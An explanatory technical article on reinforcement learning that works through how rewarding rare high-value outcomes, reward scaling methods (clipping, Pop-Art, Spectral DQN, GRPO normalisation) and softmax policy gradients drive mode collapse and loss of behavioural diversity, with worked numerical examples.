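# Rewarding rare high-value outcomes in reinforcement learning, and the cost to diversity of behaviour

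## Rewards, policies and how diversity is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program produces some behaviour, a reward function assigns the result a number, and a learning rule makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers have used it to master video games and improve chip designs, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models.

Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average reward. In some work, though, one excellent result is worth more than many fair ones. A chemist screening candidate drugs needs one that works, and a mathematician needs one proof. Designers can push a learner towards such rare successes, but this often makes its behaviour less varied. The learner may stop producing options that score a little lower, or even just as well, and settle on one kind of behaviour.

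### Policies, outcomes and rewards

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action or output. An outcome is the finished result that receives a reward, such as an answer, a program, a molecule or an episode of play. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces outcome y, and R(y) for the reward of y. The expected reward is then the average reward, with each outcome counted by how often the policy produces it:

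J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y)

In robotics or games an episode can involve a long chain of actions, each of which changes the situation. Language models usually face something simpler. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the model receives a prompt, writes a complete answer and gets one reward for the whole of it. The following example has the same one-step form. A policy can produce four outcomes:

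| Outcome | Starting probability | Reward | Contribution to the mean | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.09 |
| D | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | +9 | +0.09 |

The mean reward is 1.0. D makes up one sample in a hundred and contributes a tenth of that mean. If D's reward were 100 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 1.9 and D would contribute 1.0 of it, a little over half.

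### How training changes the policy

The simplest trainable policy keeps one adjustable number θ(y) for each outcome and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z))

The sum runs over all outcomes z, so raising θ for one outcome raises its probability and lowers the probabilities of all the others. A language model applies the same function at every step to choose its next token (a word or piece of a word).

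Training needs to know which outcomes to make more likely. The advantage of an outcome is how much better it scored than the policy's average, A(y) = R(y) − J(π). Policy-gradient methods sample outcomes and change the parameters in the direction that makes each sampled outcome more probable, weighted by its advantage:

∇J = E[ A(y) ∇ log π(y) ]

For a softmax policy in a one-step problem, the push on θ(y) equals the probability of y times its advantage, as *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) states in a lemma. The last column of the table shows the result. D's advantage is nine times the size of C's, but the policy produces D one-ninth as often, so the two pushes are equal in size. A and B score exactly the average, so for the moment they get no push. Because the push is scaled by π(y), an outcome the policy seldom produces also gets little chance to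 recover, and this feedback can end in mode collapse.

The true average J(π) is unknown in practice, so the trainer has to estimate it. Two popular methods do this by drawing several answers to the same prompt and comparing their rewards. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to learning from human feedback in language models. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

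Suppose a group of four samples contains A, A, B and D, with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 10. RLOO gives D an advantage of 10 − 1 = 9 and each of the others 1 − 4 = −3. GRPO gives them about +1.73 and −0.58. Both methods penalise A and B here, although their true advantage is zero. For RLOO, such errors average out over many groups. A group in which every sample earns the same reward provides no learning signal under either method, because every advantage is zero.

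The reward may come from a learned model of human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. The second kind is called a verifiable reward and is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lambert gives the examples of a sum of primes, where a script extracts the final number and compares it with 77, and a Fibonacci function that must pass a few unit tests. A check of the final number gives full reward to every correct answer, whichever method produced it and even if the reasoning was faulty.

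### Why a deterministic policy is always optimal

Expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can never exceed the largest one. A policy that puts all its probability on a best outcome therefore reaches the maximum. Such a policy is deterministic, so it gives the same output every time. In the four-outcome example it always produces D and earns 10, and putting any probability on A or B would lower the expected reward.

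Maximising expected reward gives no reason to keep variety even when outputs tie for best. Without D, A and B would be equally good, and a policy that always produced A would score 1, as would an even mixture of the two. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) proves more generally that, with 0/1 rewards, all policies that produce only correct answers score the same, whether they use one method or every method. The mixture that training ends with depends on the starting policy and on chance in sampling, unless the designer adds a term to the objective, such as a penalty for low entropy or for moving away from a reference policy.

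A mode is one distinct kind of good outcome, such as one method of solving a problem. Mode collapse is the concentration of a policy on one or a few modes when others are as good or nearly as good. The collapse is rarely complete. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, note that a softmax policy reaches a deterministic optimum only as its parameters go to infinity, so every outcome keeps some probability at any finite point in training. But an outcome with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear in a hundred samples, so coverage here means the number of good outcomes that a policy still produces with a probability high enough to matter.

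### Two ways to over-weight a rare outcome

A designer who cares mostly about D can raise its reward and keep the ordinary objective. Setting the reward to 100 raises D's share of the mean from 10% to about 53%, as above.

The alternative is to leave the rewards alone and change the objective, so that high rewards count for more than they do in an average. An exponential function of the reward does this. So does best-of-k, the expected highest reward among k samples:

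best-of-k(π) = E[ max(R(y₁), …, R(yₖ)) ]

With one sample, best-of-k is the expected reward, 1.0. With ten samples, the chance of at least one D is 9.6% and best-of-k is 1.86. D accounts for about 51% of that, nearly the same as its share of the mean when its reward was 100. With a hundred samples, best-of-k is 6.71, and D accounts for about 95% of it.

Raising D's reward requires someone to recognise that D is special and decide how large its reward should be, whereas best-of-k favours whatever scores highest, including outcomes that nobody foresaw and outcomes that score highly by mistake. Neither route requires variety at the optimum, since a policy that always produces D gets the top score under both. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, with a single reward function, best-of-k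 always has a deterministic optimal policy too.

### Who wants variety

Many users do not need varied answers. Someone who asks a model for one sum, for example, wants the right answer and does not need five derivations of it.

The case for variety is strongest in search. A system looking for a new algorithm or material must explore a huge space in which valuable items are rare, and a policy that repeats itself wastes its later attempts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence for this on a small scale in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. They built equal-sized sets of candidate solutions to mathematics problems, with the same expected quality per solution but different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches did better, whether the final answer came from a majority vote or from picking the best candidate. In a related test, the benefit appeared mainly on problems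 where the model could carry out the alternative approaches.

Other tasks have several valid answers. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) used 100 such puzzles, including Sudoku, mazes and Minesweeper, and measured how evenly solvers spread over the valid solutions. People spread more evenly than the AI models in all five puzzle families, and came close to a perfectly even spread in three. Creative writing is a more familiar case, because a request for a poem leaves most of the poem unspecified.

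GX-Chen and colleagues also point to uncertainty about the reward. A prompt often leaves unclear what the user wants, and a learned reward model only approximates human preferences. A policy that produces only the outcome with the highest estimated score therefore relies on that estimate being right. A policy that keeps several good candidates loses less when the estimate is wrong, provided that someone can choose among them afterwards.

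### Token entropy

Token entropy is the statistic that training software logs most often. It is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in the sampled answers. At each position the entropy is −Σ p ln p, where the sum is over the possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. It measures how spread out these probabilities are, and is zero when one token is certain.

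The problem with the average is that it combines many kinds of uncertainty. Entropy over whole outcomes has the same problem, as the four-outcome example shows. The starting policy has an entropy of 0.93. If training removed C and kept A, B and D in the same proportions relative to one another, the entropy would fall to 0.69, even though the policy would have lost only its failures. Token entropy also mixes reasoning steps with formatting, and long answers with short ones.

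Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 with six variants of reinforcement learning. In all twelve trained models, failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones, so average entropy can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes. The ranking of the methods by entropy also did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, against 71.8% with GRPO. But GTPO also had the lowest success rate over 64 attempts and kept the fewest distinct ways of solving problems, a narrowing that single-answer accuracy did not reveal.

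### Pass@k

Pass@k is best-of-k for 0/1 rewards: the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Since p is unknown, evaluators estimate pass@k from n samples of which c are correct. Plugging c/n into the formula gives a biased answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use an unbiased estimator that counts the possible groups of k samples and asks what fraction of them contain no correct one:

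pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in ten samples and k = 5, the estimator gives 0.50, while the naive formula gives 0.41. Drawing more samples can greatly increase the share of problems solved. The code model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

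Pass@k does depend on variety when k is large. Raising the sampling temperature makes outputs more random, and Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@1 and pass@k at large k can move in opposite directions during training, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256.

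Still, pass@k does not measure how many different correct answers a policy produces. If any positive reward in the four-outcome example counts as a pass, a policy that moved all the probability of B and D onto A would have the same pass@k as before, at every k. Diversity can also fall in real training without lowering pass@k. When Lee and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO, pass@32 on olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%. On a separate set of problems that allow several approaches, the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

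Large k distorts the measure in a different way, because a model with any success rate above zero eventually passes. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. A base model, before reinforcement learning, reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts, but guessing would do about as well. They propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. Across five mathematics tasks, the base model reached an 80% success rate on 1.1% of the problems, and the GRPO-trained model did so on 12.0%. A base model's lead at very large k is therefore weak evidence that it knows more methods.

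### The effective number of modes

The most direct measure counts the methods themselves. Sort the correct solutions into modes and let q(z) be the share of them that use mode z. The effective number of modes is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

N = exp( −Σ q(z) ln q(z) )

Four equally common methods give N = 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the correct solutions and the others for 1% each, N is 1.18. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, every trained model with a usable result had a lower N than its starting model. GRPO reduced the larger model's N modestly, to 89.6% of its starting value, while accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 71.8%. Training methods that kept more modes tended to have a higher pass@64, but this pattern is based on only five or six training methods per model size, with one run of each.

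This measure does not depend on how valuable each mode is. If A, B and D are three modes, the starting policy has N = 1.99. Removing D lowers N only to 1.89, although D was worth ten times as much as either of the others. Tracking rare high-value outcomes therefore requires looking at their probability separately.

Measuring diversity also depends on judging which solutions count as the same. Lee and colleagues asked people with engineering backgrounds whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, and two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs. A language model acting as judge matched the final human labels 85% of the time, about as well as one could expect. Automatic measures based on wording did much worse. Light rewording could make two solutions with the same approach look further apart than two with different approaches.

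Finally, a more accurate model produces more correct solutions from the same number of samples, and more correct solutions will include more strategies. Counts such as the one in *EliteReplay* (2026), the expected number of distinct correct strategies among k samples, therefore rise with accuracy even if the mix of strategies stays the same. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) removes this effect by comparing two training methods on exactly eight correct solutions each per problem. Only 441 of its 500 test problems had enough correct solutions from both methods. The comparison is fair on those problems but leaves out the hardest ones, where a correct answer is itself a rare outcome.

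## How the size of a reward changes what an agent learns to do

A reward's size matters only in relation to the other rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Increasing only one reward, for example from 10 to 100, can change which outcomes the agent prioritises.

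### The break-even probability

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward r, or attempt something that pays R with probability p and nothing otherwise. The attempt is worth pR on average, so it beats the sure reward when

p > r / R

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of r = 1 or make an attempt that earns R = 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attempt has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. This threshold drops to 1% when R = 100 and to 0.1% when R = 1,000, so a large enough reward can make the attempt the better choice even if it almost always fails.

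The rule applies to luck that the agent cannot control. In the four-outcome example, however, the policy produces D, so training can raise D's probability from 1% towards 100%. D is therefore the best choice whenever its reward exceeds 1. Most physical tasks involve both luck and outcomes the agent can control, since a robot can practise a difficult grip and still drop the object now and then.

In robotics, too, it is hard to set a success bonus without knowing the scale of the other reward terms. In *Text2Touch* (2025), a language model writes the reward function for a robot hand that turns objects by touch. An earlier system, Eureka, added a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the language model had written, but those rewards varied so widely in scale that no single bonus suited them all. Text2Touch instead let the language model scale the bonus, and a penalty for ending early, to fit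 the rest of its formula. Without this change, none of the rewards the model wrote led to success.

### Why rare rewards make learning noisy

A reward R that arrives with probability p has variance p(1 − p)R². Each row below has the same mean, but the noise grows quickly:

| Reward R | Probability p | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
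| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 999 | 31.6 |

An agent that learns from samples can easily misjudge a large but rare reward. For example, a gamble with a 2% chance of a reward of 100 is worth 2 on average, twice as much as a sure reward of 1. But in 50 attempts there is a 36% chance that the agent never succeeds, and the gamble then looks worthless. If the chance of success is only 0.5%, the gamble is worth 0.5 and the agent should take the sure reward. Yet there is a 22% chance that the agent succeeds at least once in 50 attempts, which makes the observed average 2 or more. The agent needs about 780 attempts to estimate the value of the 2% gamble with a standard error of 0.5.

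In a neural network, one very large error can disturb everything the network has learned. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, show that doubling the numbers a network has to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers, because the error and the top-layer weights that carry it downwards both double. Simpler learners can be less sensitive to the size of rewards. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied all rewards by 100 in a 50-state chain, using a linear method, and saw no significant change in performance.

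### Reward clipping in Atari games

Atari video games made this problem prominent because their scores differ so much from game to game. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports maximum scores ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wanted a single learning method, with the same settings throughout, to handle many games. Their system, DQN (Deep Q-Network), uses the screen image to predict the future reward of each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction.

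"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the errors, so one learning rate could work across games. The paper acknowledged that it could also hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Later versions of the agent clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has nearly the same effect.

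An agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet only a small fraction of that, but clipping reduces both to 1. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the simpler example of a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping makes every policy that always hits at least one pin optimal.

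Clipping rewards at 1 in the four-outcome example gives D the same reward as A and B. The mean reward falls to 0.91 and D's advantage to 0.09. The push on D, its probability times its advantage, drops from 0.09 to 0.0009. Training still removes C, but the push on A is now sixty times as strong as the push on D, because A is sixty times as common.

### Pop-Art normalisation

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art, which keeps the true rewards and rescales the network's prediction targets. It tracks a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets Y, and trains the network on

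(Y − μ) / σ

Changing μ or σ would normally shift all the network's predictions. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same time, which leaves the predictions unchanged when they are converted back to ordinary points. It also updates the statistics before it learns from a new target, which reduces the effect of a sudden huge reward. If each update gives the new target a weight of 1 in 10,000, the normalised target stays between −100 and 100, however large the raw reward.

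A small experiment compared Pop-Art with ordinary training when large targets were rare. The network had to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. Most were below 1,024, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training needed a very small step size to stay stable on the large examples, and it learned almost nothing between them. Pop-Art worked with steps about ten times as large and made much smaller errors.

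van Hasselt and colleagues then trained agents on 57 Atari games and recorded the typical gradient norm in each, which measures the size of the learning updates. Across 95% of the games, these norms spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and almost four with clipped ones. With Pop-Art they spanned less than two, roughly from 1 to 20. A single learning rate could therefore suit nearly all the games without hiding the real scores.

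Pop-Art also changed the agents' behaviour. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Pop-Art did at least as well as reward clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalised score was only 0.4 percentage points, but large gains on some games raised the mean difference to 34 percentage points.

Agents scored lower on some games, including Video Pinball and Star Gunner, when they learned from the true rewards instead of clipped ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain why this happened in Time Pilot. The agent with Pop-Art learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and led to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Both agents discounted future rewards so steeply that they looked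 only a dozen or so seconds ahead, and an agent that short-sighted can pursue a large immediate reward even when doing so lowers its total score.

In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) later tried a simpler correction that divides each prediction error by a single number computed from past rewards and returns. They stress that when a reward is much larger than any earlier one, this number must be recalculated to include it before the agent learns from it, or the update could be enormous.

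### When later rewards are far larger

Rescaling rewards by one number for the whole game fails when they grow as the game goes on. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, call this pattern of growth reward progressivity. For example, an investor with little capital makes small profits at first and larger ones later, and in Video Pinball a bonus multiplier grows until the player loses a ball. Once an agent finds the large rewards, they dominate its training errors. Its play in the early, low-scoring part can then get worse, so that it seldom reaches the large rewards.

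To test this, Dann and Thangarajah built a game called Ponglantis. It begins as Pong, where each point is worth 1. After ten points it switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about a thousand times larger. Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase, probably because σ jumped as soon as the agent reached Atlantis, which shrank the signals from Pong almost to nothing. An agent that compressed its predictions with a square root got somewhat further. In a harsher game, where the reward for a point doubled with every point already scored, both agents essentially failed.

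Further tests varied the size of the jump in reward. The square-root agent coped with a hundredfold increase, while Pop-Art learned reliably only when the increase was about tenfold. When Atlantis came first instead of second, every agent improved steadily. This supports the view that the order of the rewards was the main problem for Pop-Art, although their size still limited the square-root agent.

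Their solution, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into parts. Picture a row of buckets that hold 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which the reward fills from the left. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two buckets and 3.5 of the 4 units in the next, so it becomes (1, 1, 0.875, 0, …). For a positive reward r, the filled share of bucket i, counting from zero, is

rᵢ = (r − (2ⁱ − 1)) / 2ⁱ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

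The network predicts future reward separately for each bucket. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each prediction by the size of its bucket and adds the results to get the total value, so large rewards still count in full. But during training the buckets get roughly equal weight, which keeps errors about large rewards from dominating errors about small ones. Twenty-one buckets are enough for rewards of up to about two million.

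Spectral DQN scored much higher than the other agents in Ponglantis and learned to beat the computer opponent comfortably in the doubling game. Equal weighting was essential, since a version that weighted each bucket's error by its size did worse than the square-root agent. On six standard Atari games, Spectral DQN clearly beat both alternatives in three, including Video Pinball, and lost to the square-root agent in one, Centipede. None of these six games has a hundredfold jump in reward size, so Dann and Thangarajah suspect that part of the benefit came from keeping the prediction targets small.

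### Convex and concave transforms

Some methods, including clipping and square roots, apply a function to each reward. A convex function, such as a square or an exponential, gets steeper as rewards rise, so it gives the largest rewards extra weight. For positive rewards, clipping, square roots and logarithms are concave. They flatten out as rewards rise, which reduces how much large rewards outweigh small ones.

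If f is the curve and f(0) = 0, the break-even probability becomes f(r) / f(R). The table shows how far this moves the threshold for a sure reward of 1 against a gamble on 10:

| Transform of reward x | Value of 1 | Value of 10 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, exp(x/2) − 1 | 0.65 | 147.4 | 0.4% |
| Square, x² | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + x) | 0.69 | 2.40 | 29% |
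| Square root, √x | 1 | 3.16 | 32% |
| Clipping at 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Transforming rewards with a convex curve, such as squaring, or a concave one, such as the square root, can change which policy is optimal. If an agent must choose between a sure reward of 1 and a 5% chance of 10, the gamble has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent should take the sure reward. Squaring the rewards raises the gamble's expected value to 5 and leaves the sure reward at 1, so the agent gambles. If the chance of 10 is 20%, the gamble is worth 2 and is the better choice, but taking square roots lowers its value to 0.63, so the agent takes the sure reward.

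If the policy fully controls the result and receives one reward at the end, applying a strictly increasing curve to the reward does not change which outcome is best. D has the highest reward in every row of the table except the last, where it ties with A and B. The curve still affects how much D counts in training. Squaring the rewards raises D's share of the starting policy's mean reward from 10% to 53%, and taking the square root lowers it to 3%.

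Even when outcomes are certain, transforming each reward separately can change which policy is best if an episode contains several rewards. Four rewards of 2 add up to less than a single reward of 9, but their square roots add up to about 5.7, compared with 3 for the single reward. Squaring instead favours large rewards, so one reward of 10 beats ten rewards of 2, even though the ten add up to 20.

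*Incrementally Learning Functions of the Return* (2019) compares two paths in a small grid world, a risky one close to a cliff and a longer, safer one. The risky path had the better average return, −1.30 against −1.45. After a concave exponential transform that penalises falls heavily, the safe path scored better, −4.60 against −7.25. An exponential transform can favour either caution or risk, depending on the sign of its exponent, and it can also serve as the training objective.

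Concave curves can make an agent very cautious when the prize is rare. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that can move to a state worth 1, or gamble on a state worth 2/p that it reaches with probability p. The gamble is always worth twice as much on average. Suppose the agent passes the value v of the next state through the curve √(v + 1) − 1. With p = 1%, the safe option then scores 0.41 and the gamble 0.13.

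Practical methods are designed to keep the stability of a concave curve without this bias. Pohlen and colleagues apply a square-root curve to the agent's prediction of total future reward instead of to each reward. Their method undoes the curve before adding the next reward, then applies it again. They prove that this preserves the optimal policy if the environment has no randomness or the function is linear. With randomness, the agent still averages on the compressed scale, which undervalues uncertain rewards. Van Seijen and colleagues use a logarithm and reduce this problem by averaging over chance events on the original scale before converting the result to the logarithmic scale.

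Simple reward clipping is still hard to beat on Atari. Sullivan and colleagues tested PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, on 57 games. Removing clipping hurt performance badly. Adding a set of stabilising techniques recovered most of the loss, but the results were still slightly worse than with clipping. The technique that mattered most was applying a logarithmic curve to the predicted returns.

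Convex curves are useful when the policy controls the outcome and the designer wants the policy to move quickly towards the best outcomes. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) proves that multiplying each outcome's probability by an increasing, positive function of its reward, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, never lowers the expected reward. However, a policy may be unable to match these new probabilities. For example, if some high rewards came from luck, the policy cannot make that luck more likely, and the gain may vanish.

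### Reward scale in language-model training

Unlike all these curves, GRPO normalises rewards within each prompt's group. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an answer therefore gains only if it beats the others in its group, however high its absolute reward.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove any effect of a rare reward's size. In the group A, A, B and D from the previous section, D's normalised advantage stays at 1.73 even if its reward rises from 10 to 1,000. In general, when one answer in a group of G beats the others and the others tie, its advantage is √(G − 1), whatever the margin. Experiments with a model that writes biology protocols fit this pattern. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025), performance hardly changed across four ways of setting reward magnitudes.

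A large reward for one answer can still hide differences among the others in its group. Suppose answers A, B, C and D receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 10. A's normalised advantage is then 0.25 higher than C's. If D's reward rises to 100, the gap shrinks to 0.02, and training on that group barely distinguishes a fair answer from a failed one.

Unlike a fixed curve, this normalisation keeps the relative spacing of rewards inside each group, but it gives the same reward a different weight in different groups. This can distort choices that involve luck. If three answers in a group of four take a sure reward of 1 and the fourth gambles on 10 or nothing, the gamble's advantage is +1.73 when it succeeds and −1.73 when it fails. In such groups, training favours the gamble only if it succeeds more than half the time, however large the possible reward. RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation,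 keeps the correct threshold, here 10%.

Small differences have the reverse problem, because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates them. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) takes up this point for a penalty on long answers. Suppose the penalty spreads the rewards of correct answers evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is then 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation α/√12, so the shortest correct answer gets an advantage of

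(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

The designer's choice of α has cancelled out. In the experiment, normalised training quickly shortened the answers, but accuracy fell too.

With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, argue that the division over-amplifies updates on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. They found that removing it made training on easy problems more stable. As a compromise, they prefer to subtract the mean of each prompt's group but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

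Reward scale also matters when a language model trains on several rewards at once, as many now do. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the largest accounts for 91.1% of the figure that sets GRPO's normalising divisor, so differences in the smaller rewards have little effect. The paper's method bases the divisor on the correlations between rewards, which do not depend on scale. On coding tasks, it raised average accuracy over GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points across four model sizes. However, it only changes the weight of each group of answers as a whole, so a large reward still largely determines which answers in the group do best.

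*GDPO* (2026) goes further and normalises each reward separately before adding them. This protects small rewards but also removes any priority the designer expressed through size alone, so a more important reward needs an explicit weight after normalisation. In the coding tests by Hu and colleagues, GDPO's average accuracy was almost the same as GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest.

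Clipping is still used. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) adjusts rewards of 1 and −1 to encourage exploration, then clips the results to between −3 and 3. The adjustment can change which answers affect an update most, but clipping prevents any single answer from dominating the update through the size of its reward.

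## Why training samples low-value options less and less

In policy-gradient training, the update for each outcome is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so a common outcome changes faster than a rare one with the same advantage. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues from this that a policy trained on expected reward must end up producing a single outcome, even when others are just as good, and that more exploration cannot prevent it. The equation explains much about how options disappear, but it does not support a conclusion this broad.

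### How the odds between two outcomes change

The softmax function divides every outcome's exp(θ) by the same sum, so the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is simply the difference between their θ values. Under gradient ascent in very small steps, θ for outcome i rises at the rate pᵢaᵢ, where pᵢ is its probability and aᵢ its advantage. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the theorem of Sinha and colleagues:

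d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

If two outcomes have the same reward, and so the same advantage a, their log-ratio changes at the rate (pᵢ − pⱼ)a. When their reward is above average, the probability of the more common outcome grows proportionally faster, which brings it more samples and still larger updates. The argument for inevitable collapse rests on this feedback loop. When their reward is below average, the effect reverses, and the more common outcome loses probability proportionally faster. If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change.

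### The four-outcome example in three stages

At the start, the average update leaves A and B alone, lowers C and raises D. With groups of 16 samples, individual updates rarely match this average, because about 85% of groups contain no D. About 19% of all groups contain only A and B and give no signal. Another 67% of all groups contain no D but at least one C, which makes A and B look better than average. The parameters for A and B then rise, usually A's more than B's because A appears about twice as often. D's parameter stays the same, so a long run of such groups tends to make D even rarer.

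The remaining 15% of groups contain a D, and in those groups A usually loses more than B. Under RLOO the gains and losses cancel over many groups, because the penalty from a D is rarer but larger. A single C in a group gives A an advantage of +0.07, while a single D gives it −0.6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes these advantages to +0.26 and −0.26. Since groups with a C and no D are 4.5 times as common as groups with a D, A gains on B under GRPO even on average, although the two are equally good.

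D will eventually take off if the trainer samples it often enough. The table follows the exact gradient, without sampling noise, until D reaches a probability of 0.5 and then 0.9:

| | Start | D at 0.5 | D at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.044 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.039 |
| Probability of C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.017 |
| Mean reward | 1.0 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| Push on A | 0 | −1.07 | −0.35 |
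| Push on B | 0 | −0.87 | −0.32 |
| Push on C | −0.09 | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| Push on D | +0.09 | +2.28 | +0.83 |

When D reaches 0.5, A and B are still worth 1, but the mean has risen to 5.4, so they now score 4.4 below it. The push on A is twelve times as large as the one that started D's rise. Whether an option counts as low-value therefore depends on the average, which rises as training succeeds, so training can remove an outcome that was acceptable at the start.

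The table also shows the loop running backwards. A starts out twice as common as B and ends only slightly more common. Even C, which earns no reward, goes from 15% as common as A to 40%. Among outcomes below the average, the plain softmax gradient pushes the most common one down the most, whether or not it is the worst.

### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that probability ratios diverge exponentially until one outcome remains, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimiser. They are right that one outcome remains when rewards are unequal and the objective is expected reward alone, because D is then the only optimum and exact gradient ascent converges on it. The case where outcomes tie for the highest reward is harder.

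In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that under the plain softmax gradient, when two outcomes tie for best and start with different probabilities, the ratio between them keeps growing in favour of the more common one, provided that some worse outcome exists. Their proof uses v = exp(−θ), where θ is an outcome's logit, because the difference in v between two tied outcomes never changes. They leave open whether the more common outcome eventually takes all the probability.

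For a simple softmax over outcomes, the pushes on all outcomes add up to zero, so the sum of the θ values is constant. As the worse outcomes' θ values fall without limit, the θ of at least one of the best outcomes must rise without limit, so its v goes to zero. Since the differences in v are fixed, only the leader's v can go to zero, and the leader's share of the probability goes to 1.

But this collapse is slow. Suppose D is removed, so that A and B tie for best, and A starts out twice as common as B. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A is 3.8 times as common as B. When C reaches 0.1%, A is almost ten times as common, but the fall from 1% to 0.1% takes about nine times as long as all the training before it. The ratio grows more and more slowly, not exponentially, because A's advantage shrinks as the failures disappear.

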